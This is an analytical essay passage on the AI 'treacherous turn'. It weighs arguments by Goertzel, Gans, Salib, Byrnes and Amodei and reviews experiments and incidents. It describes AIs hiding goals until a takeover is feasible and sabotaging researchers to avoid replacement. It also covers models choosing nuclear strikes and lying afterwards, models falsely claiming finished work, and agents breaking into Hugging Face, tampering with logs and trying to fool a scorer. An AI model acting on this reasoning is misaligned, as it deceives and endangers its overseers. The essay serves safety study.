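All this assumes that the AI can keep up the pretence. Ben Goertzel, in *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*, argues that a developing AI would probably come to hold the values people teach it. An earlier version of the essay, for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, gives three conditions for this. The AI must grow gradually from below human level to human level, people must teach it human values consistently and thoroughly through real situations, and it must not have much more computing power than it needs to do what its teachers ask.

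Goertzel thinks that under those conditions, having human values would be much simpler than faking them, because lies multiply and soon become hard to keep track of. People who live in a foreign culture often end up sincerely adopting it. He also suggests that people save mental effort by using the same brain machinery to be themselves and to simulate other people, which is easier when those people have similar values to their own.

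The LessWrong entry *Treacherous Turn* replies that many different tasks reward an AI for being more capable in general, but relatively few reward it for having exactly human goals. Training could therefore easily produce an AI that understands people well but has different goals. The entry leaves open how common deception would be and how easily small errors in an AI's values would matter.

Goertzel's argument also depends on how much the AI has to fake. The factory AI's goal is to make paperclips, which its owners also want, so it doesn't have to imitate a complete human personality with opinions about friendship and art. For years, its best ordinary plan may be almost the same as its best pretence, and it has to hide only what it would do with more power. Whether or not it is pretending, it has to understand accurately what its owners want, because it can't do its job otherwise.

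An AI whose preferences differ from its owners' needs an extra step to fake sharing them, because it has to work out what they would like to see. Goertzel assumes the AI has no computing power to spare. In that case the extra step could reduce its output, and he may be right that training would favour an AI that simply shares its owners' preferences. But an AI may get more computing power later in its development, which would make pretending easier if it had already acquired a narrow goal, although an AI that had acquired human values by then may have no wish to pretend.

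Goertzel drew on an argument by Richard Loosemore, who imagines an AI that drugs everybody into happiness even though it understands that its creators would hate the plan. Loosemore asks why such an AI wouldn't have ignored its instructions all along, for example by writing a sonnet when asked to stack blocks. This is a good objection if the AI is bad at pursuing its goal, but it doesn't work against the treacherous AI, which stacks the blocks because a disobedient AI wouldn't last long.

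Goertzel calls his claims "far from definitively proven", and allows that they may be true of some kinds of AI and not others.

### Would it build a stronger AI to help?

So far, the AI's chance of success has risen over time without the AI doing anything to raise it. An AI that wants to take over could try to raise it by building the capability it lacks. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2018) argues that a paperclip AI might choose not to do this, for the same reason people should hesitate to build the paperclip AI.

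His model is a "jungle economy", in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. People are ranked by strength, and the AI starts at the bottom with nothing. It can use resources to become stronger, and then seize whatever the people below it own. If each person has 10 units of steel and each step up the ranking uses up 4, the AI gains 6 units per step, so it climbs to the top and takes everything. If the steps instead use up 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and then 12 units, it stops before the sixth, because that step would use up 12 units and bring in only 10.

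The AI also has to rob weaker people first, because it needs their steel to challenge stronger ones. It therefore has to be able to take the first step without giving anything up.

Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in it. The paperclip AI would have to create such a specialist and tell it to accumulate power. But the specialist would become stronger than its creator, want every resource for its own purpose and take the steel from the paperclip factory. The paperclip AI foresees that it would end up making no clips, so it never switches the specialist on.

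The paperclip AI would still switch on an AI that researches better ways of making paperclips, because that AI can't seize anything. The research AI wouldn't create a power specialist either, because the specialist would endanger it too. In Gans's model, all these AIs stay weak and get their resources by trading, so they can't make people worse off.

The conclusion depends heavily on the specialist being certain to rob its creator. If ordinary business is worth 100 units and a loyal specialist would bring in a million, the paperclip AI should switch it on if the chance of loyalty is more than one in ten thousand. An AI with an open-ended goal would take enormous risks in creating other AIs, just as it would in attempting a takeover.

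Gans considers whether the paperclip AI could give the specialist a safer goal, such as collecting resources, handing them over and then stopping. He doubts it, because the specialist could never be sure its job was finished and might keep gathering power in case its creator needed more. But the paperclip AI might instead tell the specialist to maximise the number of paperclips in the world. If the specialist really had that goal, its creator wouldn't mind losing the factory to it.

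Gans also admits that his result fails if an AI can become more capable while keeping its original goal. Such an AI wouldn't need a separate specialist, and nothing in his model would stop it from seizing everything. He says his paper can't settle whether an AI could keep its goal as it becomes more capable.

Peter Salib, a law professor, makes a related argument in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that doesn't rely on specialists. He calls Gans's assumptions contestable but agrees that a more capable AI could threaten the one that created it. He considers a paperclip AI that tries to pass on its own goal. If the goal covers only the clips each AI makes itself, a new AI with an exact copy of that goal becomes a competitor. An AI whose goal covers every clip in the world avoids this problem, but Salib thinks training will usually reward an AI only for what it does itself.

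Even if both AIs learn from the same reward, they may learn different goals. Training that rewards paperclips might teach the first AI to value *bending metal* into clip shapes. If it builds a more capable successor and trains it with the same reward, the successor might discover that casting clips in moulds is faster and come to value casting instead. The successor would make more paperclips, but that would be a very bad outcome by the standard of the first AI's goal. The first AI can't simply copy its goal into the successor either, because the goal is spread across billions of numbers in its network that it can't interpret.

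Whether an AI would improve itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising that an improved AI could be dangerous to it, and giving an improved AI the right goal. Salib thinks it will most likely recognise the danger first, then learn to improve itself, and learn to give an improved AI the right goal last. In that case, it would stop at roughly human level and wait. He predicts that AI progress will plateau at that point, "at least if AIs have their way".

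Salib accepts several exceptions. An AI that doesn't recognise the danger won't hesitate, and one that has solved the problem of goals doesn't need to. An AI might make millions of exact copies of itself, which would work well if its goal didn't refer to itself, although large groups can behave in ways none of their members intended. It might also buy faster hardware without changing its goal. Salib thinks this would be a relatively limited improvement and that people could notice it if it meant building a chip factory, but an AI that can rent computers doesn't need to build one.

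When Salib wrote, GPT-4 didn't seem very good at machine-learning research. AI companies now use their own models for some of that work. This use isn't a fair test of Salib's prediction, because nobody has shown that these models have the kind of goal he describes, and people still decide which models to build. While they do, an AI's reluctance to help with the research matters only if it can refuse or do the work badly.

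Salib writes that AIs that feared a successor might secretly corrupt researchers' data, add bugs to their code or damage their hardware. They would have another motive, since people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. An AI could therefore decline to improve itself and still act against its owners.

That motive also weakens Salib's case for waiting. Suppose a stronger successor would have a 10% chance of sharing the AI's goal if the AI built it today, and a 90% chance if the AI waited five years. If there is a 10% chance each year that its owners will replace the AI, waiting gives it a 53% chance of getting a successor with the right goal, so it waits. If the yearly chance of replacement is 50%, waiting gives it less than a 3% chance, so it does better to build the successor now and take the 10% chance.

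## Can training on weak systems rule the plan out for good?

So far, we have assumed that the factory AI's narrow goal is already fixed. But developers train an AI while it is weak, when any attempt at large-scale harm would fail and lead them to get rid of it. One essayist, who has dabbled in machine learning but claims no expertise, argues that this would give an AI a general aversion to harm. The aversion would remain when a drastic plan became feasible, so training would have ruled out the plan.

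### The deletion valley

A neural network contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine how it behaves. Training looks for values that score well on some measure. A developer would have to try every combination to be sure of finding the best values, the *global maximum*, which is impossible. Training instead makes small changes that raise the score until no small change helps. It has then reached a *local maximum*, like a walker in fog who always goes uphill and stops on a hill that may not be the highest. Occasional large jumps can lead to a higher maximum, but searching further takes time and money, so developers stop when the score is high enough.

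The essayist imagines an AI that runs a paint factory and keeps trying new ways to make red paint. One day it cuts off a security guard's arm and finds that this produces a lot of red. Its score rises briefly, but after it does the same to three more people, its owners delete it, and it can't make any more paint.

The essayist describes a graph of the AI's eventual reward against the harm it does, with two peaks and a valley between them. The first peak is "mount nefarious", where the AI gains from small harms that nobody traces back to it, such as arranged accidents. In the valley, called "deletion valley", an AI that kills a hundred people is deleted, and one that kills ten thousand also brings down the company that works on it. The second peak is the highest, because everybody is dead and nobody can switch the AI off. A system that learns by trial and error doesn't reach it, because every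 step into the valley ends in deletion.

The essayist compares this training to selective breeding, which quickly made dogs docile. An AI that shuts down when asked gets more computing power and better successors, so accepting shutdown is its best strategy unless it can carry out the drastic plan. By the time it could, its instincts would have formed while the plan was impossible. A rule against killing more than a certain number of people is also simpler, and so easier to learn, than the same rule with an exception for killing all eight billion.

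The argument assumes that AI progresses fairly slowly and that taking over the world is hard. An AI that jumped from being able to kill one person to being able to conquer the world would skip the valley. The essayist thinks such a jump is very unlikely but mostly doesn't argue for either assumption. The argument also depends on people punishing harm consistently. If an army trains an AI by rewarding it for massacring a criminal gang, then rebels, then a whole country, the AI has no valley to cross.

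### Two rules that fit the same training

Owners can delete an AI only for harm they discover. The essayist concedes that small hidden harms survive selection, and this weakens the argument more than the essayist acknowledges.

Suppose a factory AI normally makes 1,000 units of paperclips, and a harmful shortcut would add 50. If its owners catch it, they delete it and it makes nothing. An AI that takes the shortcut when there is a 1% chance of discovery makes 0.99 × 1,050 = 1,039.5 units on average, compared with 1,000 for one that never takes it. Selection for paperclip production therefore favours the AI that takes the shortcut, and would do so for any risk of discovery below about 4.8%.

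But that AI has to predict well which shortcuts its owners will catch. If they catch 10% of the shortcuts it considers safe, its average falls to 945 and the AI that never does harm scores higher. So the essayist may be right about very weak systems, which predict this badly and do best with a blanket aversion. As their judgement improves, the same selection starts to favour AIs that make exceptions, so the aversion has to persist through training that no longer supports it.

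The point about simplicity also depends on which rules we compare. "Don't do anything that would get you deleted" is just as short as "don't kill people". It needs no special clause about eight billion deaths, yet it permits a takeover once nobody could delete the AI afterwards.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI designs that would learn and plan somewhat as a brain does, expects this kind of substitution. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he writes that algorithms built to maximise an objective by any available means turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

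Training also provides no examples from the deep part of the valley, since no developer would let an AI kill a hundred people in order to delete it afterwards. The AI has to extrapolate what it learns about mass killing from much smaller offences or from what it has read, and this can go wrong. In the essayist's example, an apple-picking machine trained only on red apples may learn to pick red things, and it keeps doing so in an orchard of green apples, where the rule is useless. A learned rule can persist after the conditions that produced it have changed, as the argument requires, but the AI may have learned the wrong rule.

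### Reasoning across the valley

In the essay, a system can't cross the valley if it has to try each step. A planner can work out what lies on the other side without hurting anyone first. The essayist allows that training could produce a planner, for example if one part of the AI learned to answer "How do I maximise the score?" and another part acted on the answer.

An AI can imagine a takeover without having a reason to attempt one. If training has taught the AI to count harm to people heavily against a plan when it scores plans, then understanding a takeover better will only make it see more harm. But if training has merely made the AI slow to come up with such plans, a larger search or a hint from outside could undo the protection. In either case, the AI would behave well throughout training.

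The essayist argues that training would weed out the dangerous planners, and compares two AIs to show how. Fred is a fanatic with one fixed goal, while Charlie has changeable goals and no interest in finding the best possible result. Asked for the best colour for a shop front, Charlie recommends light green after a few days. Fred runs simulations for a year and finds a shade that is 2% more appealing. Fred also spends some of its time plotting to take over the world, while Charlie spends all its time on the job. When the owners announce that the next version will make blue paint instead of red, Charlie accepts the upgrade. Fred would lose everything it cares about, so it rebels, however slim its chances, and the owners delete it.

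The story about the shop front shows only that Fred is bad at deciding when to stop thinking. A maximiser that counted the year's lost sales would have stopped much earlier. Fred also needn't spend long plotting a takeover. If it spends 0.1% of its time checking whether one has become feasible, it makes 999 units for every 1,000 of Charlie's, and ordinary variation in output could easily hide the difference.

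The announcement about blue paint is a better test. An AI that expects to lose its goal soon has a reason to attempt a takeover early, so developers who keep changing their systems' goals would probably expose some Freds. They would miss any that saw no hope in rebelling or expected to keep their goal by performing well.

### Blocking one route at a time

Developers can also forbid particular actions, but a planner may then switch to the most similar one they haven't forbidden. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* returns to the AI that plans to make people happy by giving them heroin, but this time its programmers notice the plan.

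The programmers subtract 100 points for giving people heroin, so the AI plans to give them cocaine. They ban the other known drugs, and it plans to research a new one. When they ban forcing any mind-altering drug on people, it plans to build a separate machine to administer the drugs, then to pay humans to do it, and then to advertise voluntary heroin use. After each patch, the AI seems fine until it gets slightly smarter. By the time it thinks of altering people's brains to produce their own opiates, it is too capable for the programmers to edit it against its will.

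This problem arises only under three conditions. First, the AI must be searching for something, so that whatever made the first action attractive also makes similar actions attractive. Second, its world must be too complicated for people to list all those similar actions. In noughts and crosses, a ban on the centre square works because anyone can check that no other square does the same job. Third, the programmers must be unable to state exactly what they want, because otherwise a single instruction would cover every bad action. Arbital concludes that an AI should choose from kinds of plans that people have approved, instead of from everything they haven't yet banned.

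An AI might instead learn the general rule behind the bans. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. When its owners forbid it to break white vases, it breaks a blue one, and then a red one. It would do better to infer that it shouldn't break vases. The post also describes a more ambitious hope, that an AI could learn from bans on vacuuming the cat and bleaching paintings that it shouldn't imprison small children either. It raises the possibility that the AI might learn to manipulate people instead.

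One commenter on the post found the example unrealistic, because a child whose grandfather yells at him for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that he may break the blue ones. Another pointed out that neural networks tend to learn the smoothest rule that fits their examples, and a rule about all vases is smoother than a list of colours. A third replied that this helps only when the unwanted rule is the more complicated one. If people reward an AI by pressing a button, "reward comes from the button" is a very simple rule that fits everything the AI has seen. The author later wrote that they no longer really agreed with the post.

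A commenter cites at least one real case of the problem. Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, devised strategies for a naval wargame. Rule changes blocked its strategies several times, and each time it found a similar one that the new rules allowed. A game with fixed rules and a clear winner suits this kind of search unusually well, so the case shows that the problem can occur, but not how often it would occur in systems that learn from human writing.

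A commenter under the Arbital article doubts that anyone sensible would build an AI to maximise something with a list of exceptions, because that looks "totally doomed". On this view, the problem is a reason to avoid that design, but we can learn little from it about others, such as AIs that act on human approval. The article's author replied that approval-based agents would probably end up searching for a maximum too, once somebody worked out the design in detail.

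*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argues instead that the answer depends on how many routes to power an AI has. An AI with many routes can get around its inhibitions, but if it has only a few, developers have fewer neighbouring routes to block. Fairly crude training against obvious kinds of bad behaviour might then be enough.

The chance of blocking every route depends heavily on how many there are. Suppose developers have a 95% chance of giving the AI an effective inhibition against any one route, and that success on one route doesn't affect the chance of success on the others. They would then have an 86% chance of blocking all the routes if there are three, but only a 0.6% chance if there are a hundred. A general aversion to harming people would do much better, because it would cover many routes at once.

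As an AI becomes more capable, it finds more ways to reach its goal, so inhibitions that were once sufficient may no longer be. Carlsmith mentions that an AI with an inhibition against killing may have none against designing another system that kills, a possibility developers could easily overlook.

### The dispute over *The Adolescence of Technology*

All of this assumes that the AI searches for the best way to reach a goal. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, challenged that assumption in a January 2026 essay. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

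In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei opposes the argument that an AI trained on many different tasks will find power useful for all of them, and will therefore learn to seek power everywhere. He says people mistake this vague argument for a proof. He thinks it assumes that models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and pursue it by pure reasoning about consequences. According to him, Anthropic's researchers have found that models are far more complex. Models first learn a range of humanlike motives, or personas, from a vast amount of human writing. Later training seems to select among these personas more than it installs a new goal. It can also teach a model *how* to do its work, so the model needn't work out a method from its goal.

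If that is right, developers can rule out drastic plans by giving a model a character that wouldn't carry them out. Anthropic trains its model Claude on a document it calls a constitution, which explains values and the reasons for them instead of listing forbidden acts. Amodei is fairly optimistic that this will hold up in new situations, but says there is no way to know for sure. He also expects hidden flaws in training to show up especially when AIs become more powerful than humans, because the range of things they can do then expands radically. The deletion-valley argument depends on the aversion holding at that same point.

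He also doesn't think that a model without a narrow goal is safe. He thinks it might rebel because it has read many stories about AIs that rebel, decide that humanity deserves extermination for how it treats animals, or conclude that it is in a video game whose object is to defeat all the other players. He reports that Claude, after cheating in an experiment that forbade cheating, then behaved destructively in other ways, as if it had concluded that it was a bad person. So a model can learn something quite different from both "do no harm" and "don't get caught" from a ban that people enforce imperfectly.

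In *On the Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, accuses Amodei of attacking a straw man. He says that power is useful for almost any goal or set of goals, and that an AI that followed rules or tried to be virtuous would also see reasons to become more powerful. He accepts that today's models are psychologically complex, but thinks this is a way of coping with their limitations, and that a sufficiently advanced AI should "get over it" and act optimally.

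A reader of that review quotes Yudkowsky's reply to Amodei that the number of goals makes no difference. Suppose an AI wants paperclips and staples, but a billion paperclips would be enough. Once it has them, it turns everything else into staples, and people are no better off than if it had wanted only staples. The same happens with a hundred such goals, because almost everything goes to whichever goal is slowest to reach its limit.

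This is a good answer to the word "single", as long as none of the hundred goals is about people. It doesn't answer the other half of Amodei's claim, because it assumes that the AI chooses actions by scoring their outcomes, and a persona may not work like that. One defender of Amodei describes a programming agent that understands why taking over the world would make it more likely to finish its program. The agent ignores the idea because training shaped it to write code, not to maximise the probability that the code gets written. Skilled people also often recognise the right move from experience, where a novice tries to reason it out.

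The defender admits that putting humans on the Moon required reasoning about outcomes. A critic in the same discussion argues that a system without much of that reasoning will be too weak for what people want from it, and that somebody else could then build a stronger one with fewer restraints. This changes the question from what training can do to what competing developers will do.

Byrnes offers the most specific account of how the change would come about. He thinks that, in practice, an AI can find the actions needed to do impressive things only by imitating people who already know what to do or by searching for actions that bring about what it wants. He believes language models get nearly all their abilities from imitation and are not ruthless because the people they imitate mostly aren't. But he expects imitation to eventually stop being enough. If millions of language models were sealed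 in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years, they could develop new sciences and industries only if something in the box selected which new ideas to keep. Byrnes argues that the only reliable way to do this is to check what the ideas achieve, and that over the centuries this selection would dilute whatever the models had learned from people.

One commenter points out that humans invented science and industry by reasoning about outcomes, and their social instincts kept most of them from becoming ruthless. A model that began as an imitation of humans might keep similar instincts while it learned to invent. Byrnes agrees that evolution gave people such instincts, but says nobody yet knows how to build them into the kind of AI he studies. The commenter also notes that developers increasingly train language models on results, which makes it less certain that imitation still explains most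 of what the models can do.

Five months after Amodei's essay, Byrnes still held in *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate* (2026) that there are strong reasons to expect a superintelligence to be ruthless unless there is a breakthrough in alignment. His prediction is about systems that don't exist yet, so the good behaviour of current models can't refute it.

Training on results weakens an AI's aversion to harm only where harmful shortcuts score better. In the paperclip example, they scored better when the owners caught fewer than about one in twenty. Developers who catch more than that can make avoiding them the higher-scoring choice, at least for shortcuts small enough to come up in training.

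## What have experiments and incidents shown?

An AI that has learned not to get caught may behave for years exactly like one that has learned not to harm people. To find out which kind they have, the owners of the factory AI would have to make a takeover feasible, or appear feasible, without changing anything else.

### A test that would separate the four cases

The owners can run thousands of copies of the same AI with the same goal, which researchers can't do with people. Suppose they put the copies in simulated factories for 100 days. In some factories, seizing the country's steel never becomes feasible, and in the rest it does on day 50. Where it does, some copies get no warning, some get an email on day 50 that mentions the idea, and some learn on day 1 what will change on day 50.

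| | No warning | An email on day 50 mentions the idea | The AI learns on day 1 about day 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not considered | Carries on, unless its search reaches the plan | Weighs the plan and may act | Carries on, unless the news leads its search to the plan |
| Rejected | Acts if something makes it score the plan again | Scores the plan again and may act | Starts to postpone the plan if it looks that far ahead |
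| Postponed | Acts when waiting longer no longer pays | The same | Prepares, and avoids risks to its position, from day 1 |
| Ruled out | Refrains | Refrains | Refrains |

If the AI switches to the drastic plan on day 50, training has not ruled the plan out. But the switch alone doesn't show whether the AI had been waiting for the chance or only thought of the plan that day, so the owners would have to look at the first 49 days to find out.

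On day 10, the owners could offer every copy the chance to cheat a supplier. An AI that is waiting for a takeover has more reason to refuse. If the copies that know about day 50 cheat less often than copies in factories where nothing will change, the owners should worry that they are waiting for a takeover.

The email can give the AI a plan it would never have found on its own, so the owners need fresh copies of the AI for each version of the test. They need many copies, because if an AI takes the drastic action in 3% of runs, there is still about a 5% chance of seeing no case in 100 runs.

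The AI also has to believe the opportunity is real, because a patient AI that suspects a test will not act, and will look like an AI that has ruled the plan out. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) described putting an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sealed test environment. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was.

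Nobody seems to have fully tested this question. The evidence comes from toy worlds, role-play and accidents. The accidents involved forbidden actions, such as breaking into a company's computers, but none threatened to kill or disempower people on a large scale.

### The shopkeeper and the bow

In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, an AI risk researcher, described a toy model of the treacherous turn with characters from a *Legend of Zelda* video game. Link, the AI, wants hearts. A shopkeeper wants Link to drop jewels into a pot, and rewards him with hearts from a machine. Link could get more hearts by working the machine himself, but blocks of ice surround it, and the shopkeeper can terminate him and fine him heavily. The world also contains a bow that can break ice and kill the shopkeeper. Some of the jewels are behind ice too, so the shopkeeper has a reason to let Link have the bow.

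Michaël Trazzi turned the story into a program with a grid of 24 squares. Link has 200 steps and carries a bow from the start. For the first 100 steps, an arrow kills the shopkeeper half the time, and Link loses the equivalent of 10 hearts if it misses. He loses the equivalent of 100 hearts if he uses the machine while the shopkeeper is alive. After step 100, an arrow always kills the shopkeeper.

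Trazzi trained Link with a simple method that keeps a table of how much reward each action has led to in each situation. After training, Link collected jewels for 100 steps and then killed the shopkeeper.

Ashcraft, Karra and colleagues (2025) point out in *Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the agent had only memorised one sequence of moves, although its behaviour looks like a treacherous turn. It fails completely if Link starts on a different square. It also learned what killing the shopkeeper was worth by doing it repeatedly in earlier rounds of training, which no real supervisor would allow.

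The program also does poorly on the four-way test, because Link's moves in the first half don't show whether he rejected the attack at 50% odds or postponed it. The better bow arrives at step 100 whatever he does, so he has nothing to prepare either way.

Ashcraft and colleagues tried to get the same behaviour from a neural network, which can handle new situations. They placed the objects at random in each round and changed the rewards so that, once Link had the better bow, killing the shopkeeper always gave a higher reward than collecting jewels. The attempt failed because the network stopped exploring once it had learned to collect jewels, and it kept collecting them even though attacking would have brought a higher reward.

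Here the agent could have taken the drastic action and earned more reward by doing so, but it didn't. This result is closest to *not considered*. It supports the idea that an agent can learn to do ordinary work and miss a better option, at least if it is a small network that learns by trial and error and wasn't trained on stories about robot uprisings.

The researchers then deliberately trained Link to commit the betrayal. They ran eight copies of the world in parallel. In four of them, Link never got the better bow and was rewarded only for jewels. In the other four, he had the bow from the start and was rewarded only for killing the shopkeeper and using the machine. When the researchers later gave Link the bow partway through a round, he behaved well before getting it and attacked afterwards in 88 out of 100 rounds. The figures for two other training methods were 75 and 89.

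They got a cleaner result in a second toy world, made by Google DeepMind, where the shortest path to a goal crosses a forbidden square. A supervisor was present half the time and punished the agent for stepping on the square only then. The agent learned, with 100% accuracy, to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent and avoid it when the supervisor was present.

Ashcraft and colleagues don't count either result as a true treacherous turn, because the training directly rewarded the bad behaviour. They are right that no AI was waiting for a chance to misbehave in either case. But they also note that the behaviour is indistinguishable from a true treacherous turn, so an overseer who sees an AI turn against them can't infer that it planned to.

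In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt found that behaviour could change suddenly between agents that had the same actions available. They trained agents of varying ability on rewards that didn't quite match what the designers wanted. In one task, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway, and its reward was the average speed of all the traffic. Smaller networks merged, but larger ones stopped the car on the ramp and kept it there. This raised the average speed because merging slowed down the many cars already on the road.

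Every network had the same reward and could have stopped the car, but only the larger ones learned that doing so earned more reward. This resembles the chess program that discovers a sacrifice after a hardware upgrade, and it shows that a gradual increase in ability can produce a sudden change in behavior. However, each network was a separate agent, so none of them had been behaving well for strategic reasons until it became more capable.

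### A nuclear strike on the menu

Somebody can describe a drastic action to a language model, so the model doesn't have to discover it by trial and error. In *Nuclear Deployed!*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models the job of running a country at war or a biology laboratory. The goals in the four scenarios were to become a dominant power through war, resist an invasion, win international recognition in biology, and fight pandemics with genetic technology. In each round, the model explained its reasoning and picked from a short list of actions. Exactly one action on the list was catastrophic, such as a nuclear strike in the war scenarios.

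A second model, GPT-4o-mini, described what happened next, and the researchers set it to report a bad result three times out of four. They also made sure the agent couldn't fully achieve its task by acceptable means. The agent had the authority to take the catastrophic action. It could ask its superior for permission first, but the superior always refused.

Each model went through each scenario 100 times, for up to 30 rounds each time, for a total of 4,800 runs. For most models, between 13% and 99% of the runs ended in the catastrophic action. Nearly three quarters of the decisions to take that action came within the first ten rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception and never used the weapon in the war scenarios.

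The other 9,600 runs tested what the model said when somebody investigated. It could admit what it had done, deny it, be vague or blame somebody else. In a further experiment with GPT-4o, the share of dishonest answers rose from 15% to 72% as the penalty for admitting the act increased from diplomatic condemnation to nuclear retaliation. Concealing an act afterwards needs no long-term plan.

A smaller experiment, again with GPT-4o, is the most useful part of the study for the question of feasibility. The researchers changed one feature of the scenario at a time, and the model used the catastrophic action more often when they described it as more effective. Only the stated odds changed, not the model or the task, so this comes closer to the four-way test than anything else in the study. The result is what one would expect from a system that rejects a plan when it looks unlikely to work and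 accepts it when its odds look better.

GPT-4o also used the action more often when the news was worse. That fits the break-even formula, because bad news lowers the value of the ordinary plan.

Other results don't fit an agent with a narrow goal. GPT-4o used the weapon less often when the researchers described more deaths. An agent that cared only about winning the war would ignore the deaths unless they affected the war. Raising the importance of the task made no clear difference. GPT-4o seems to have weighed the task against the harm, sometimes very badly.

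The scenarios are also very artificial. The strike was on the list, so the model didn't have to think of it, and the study provides no evidence about plans that a search would miss. Nothing the model did early on could make the strike more effective later, so the study can't detect preparation either. The models may have treated the scenario as a story, in which a weapon introduced early usually gets used. Adding an option to stop making decisions sharply reduced catastrophic actions, but they remained frequent.

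Telling the model that it needed permission had a much larger effect. GPT-4o then broke the rule, or defied a refusal, in fewer than 2% of runs in every scenario. The researchers needed 1,000 runs per scenario to see these cases. Even a few violations in a thousand would be too many for a system with real weapons.

### Are the failures coherent?

An AI that postpones a drastic plan has to keep the same aim through a long stretch of work. That should be difficult if models become more erratic the longer they work.

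Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by giving models the same question at least 30 times. They split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of a model's error that repeats, as when the model picks the same wrong answer every time, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if all the mistakes are consistent and 1 if none are.

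Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were also less coherent, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones. The pattern therefore can't be explained only by difficult questions taking longer.

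Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. With increasing size, the networks' bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they improved more at aiming for the right point than at reaching it reliably.

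Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AIs may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That would make a long-postponed takeover less likely. But error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, and it can rise while the model becomes better at pursuing a goal. Suppose a small model's error is 100, with 60 from bias and 40 from variance, and a larger model's error is 10, with 2 from bias and 8 from variance. Error-incoherence has doubled from 40% to 80%, even though the larger model's bias and variance are both much smaller.

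The tasks also had right answers, and these models had been rewarded in training for giving them. The researchers worry that where developers reward the wrong thing, that mistake would become the main source of error as models improve, because the other sources would shrink towards zero. The factory AI is an example of an AI rewarded for the wrong thing.

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a researcher who uses Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for long research projects reports that they skip the awkward parts of a large task, claim to have finished, and often cheat when the task is very hard. These errors tend to make the work look more successful than it is. He suspects that they come from a mix of habits that scored well in training, not from a coherent hidden goal, and gives a 70% chance that these particular problems will shrink greatly within a year.

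This is one person's experience with unusually difficult work, but it fits the argument that training can reward undetected shortcuts. It also suggests that a model may keep pushing in the same direction without a stable long-term goal, if every hard task brings out a habit of seeking apparent success.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is their account.

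The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back a string of characters as proof. The test makers estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be broken into that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for each other and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack.

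The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the right string without solving the task. But they believed that a scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for getting the string the wrong way, so they set out to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it, hoping to find clues on Hugging Face's computers. METR concludes that learning to fool the scorer mattered more to them than stealing solutions. OpenAI wasn't running any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the string.

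An incident on 11 July came close to showing agents take up a drastic action once it became feasible. Early that morning, one agent found a way to access files on Hugging Face's servers and another confirmed that it worked. Participation among the agents using the message board rose from about 20% to more than 90% that day, although the models and their tasks were the same as the day before.

But that morning, the message that showed the attack could work also gave the other agents the idea and a working method, and they received assignments soon afterwards. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. Some agents may never have thought of attacking Hugging Face, some may have thought it hopeless, and some may just have done what another agent asked. The incident shows that the attack wasn't ruled out for most of them, but we can't tell from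 it which of these explanations applied to which agents.

The agents also worked towards access they didn't yet have, though over days rather than years. Almost two days before the breakthrough, the agent that had started the message board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked whether anyone had login details. Another agent found some the next day.

Some agents even ruined their own chances on the test to learn something useful to the others. This resembles the sacrifice that would reveal a postponed plan, but the recruiters looked for agents with little to lose, such as those that had nearly used up their computing budget, and the benefit went to other agents. A system that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to volunteer, so either these agents valued the group's success or their training had made them cooperative. METR found that they were generally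 inclined to help their peers.

The first agent also gave its notes to a new agent that had the same task and a larger budget, and the new agent went on to organise hundreds of others. An agent that runs for only a day can therefore contribute to a plan that takes a week. Hägele and colleagues thought errors would be hard to correct in the real world, where an agent can't undo an action to try it several times and average the results. These agents partly overcame that problem by checking each other's findings. They also duplicated work and quarrelled, and as far as METR could see, they never found a general way to beat the scorer.

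At least 20% of the agents in METR's records showed a clear interest in tampering with the logs of their own actions, and about 7% managed it on a small scale. In the cases METR saw, the agents wanted to fool the automatic scorer, not people. Unlike Bostrom's treacherous AI, they wrote their intentions in their reasoning, which OpenAI could read.

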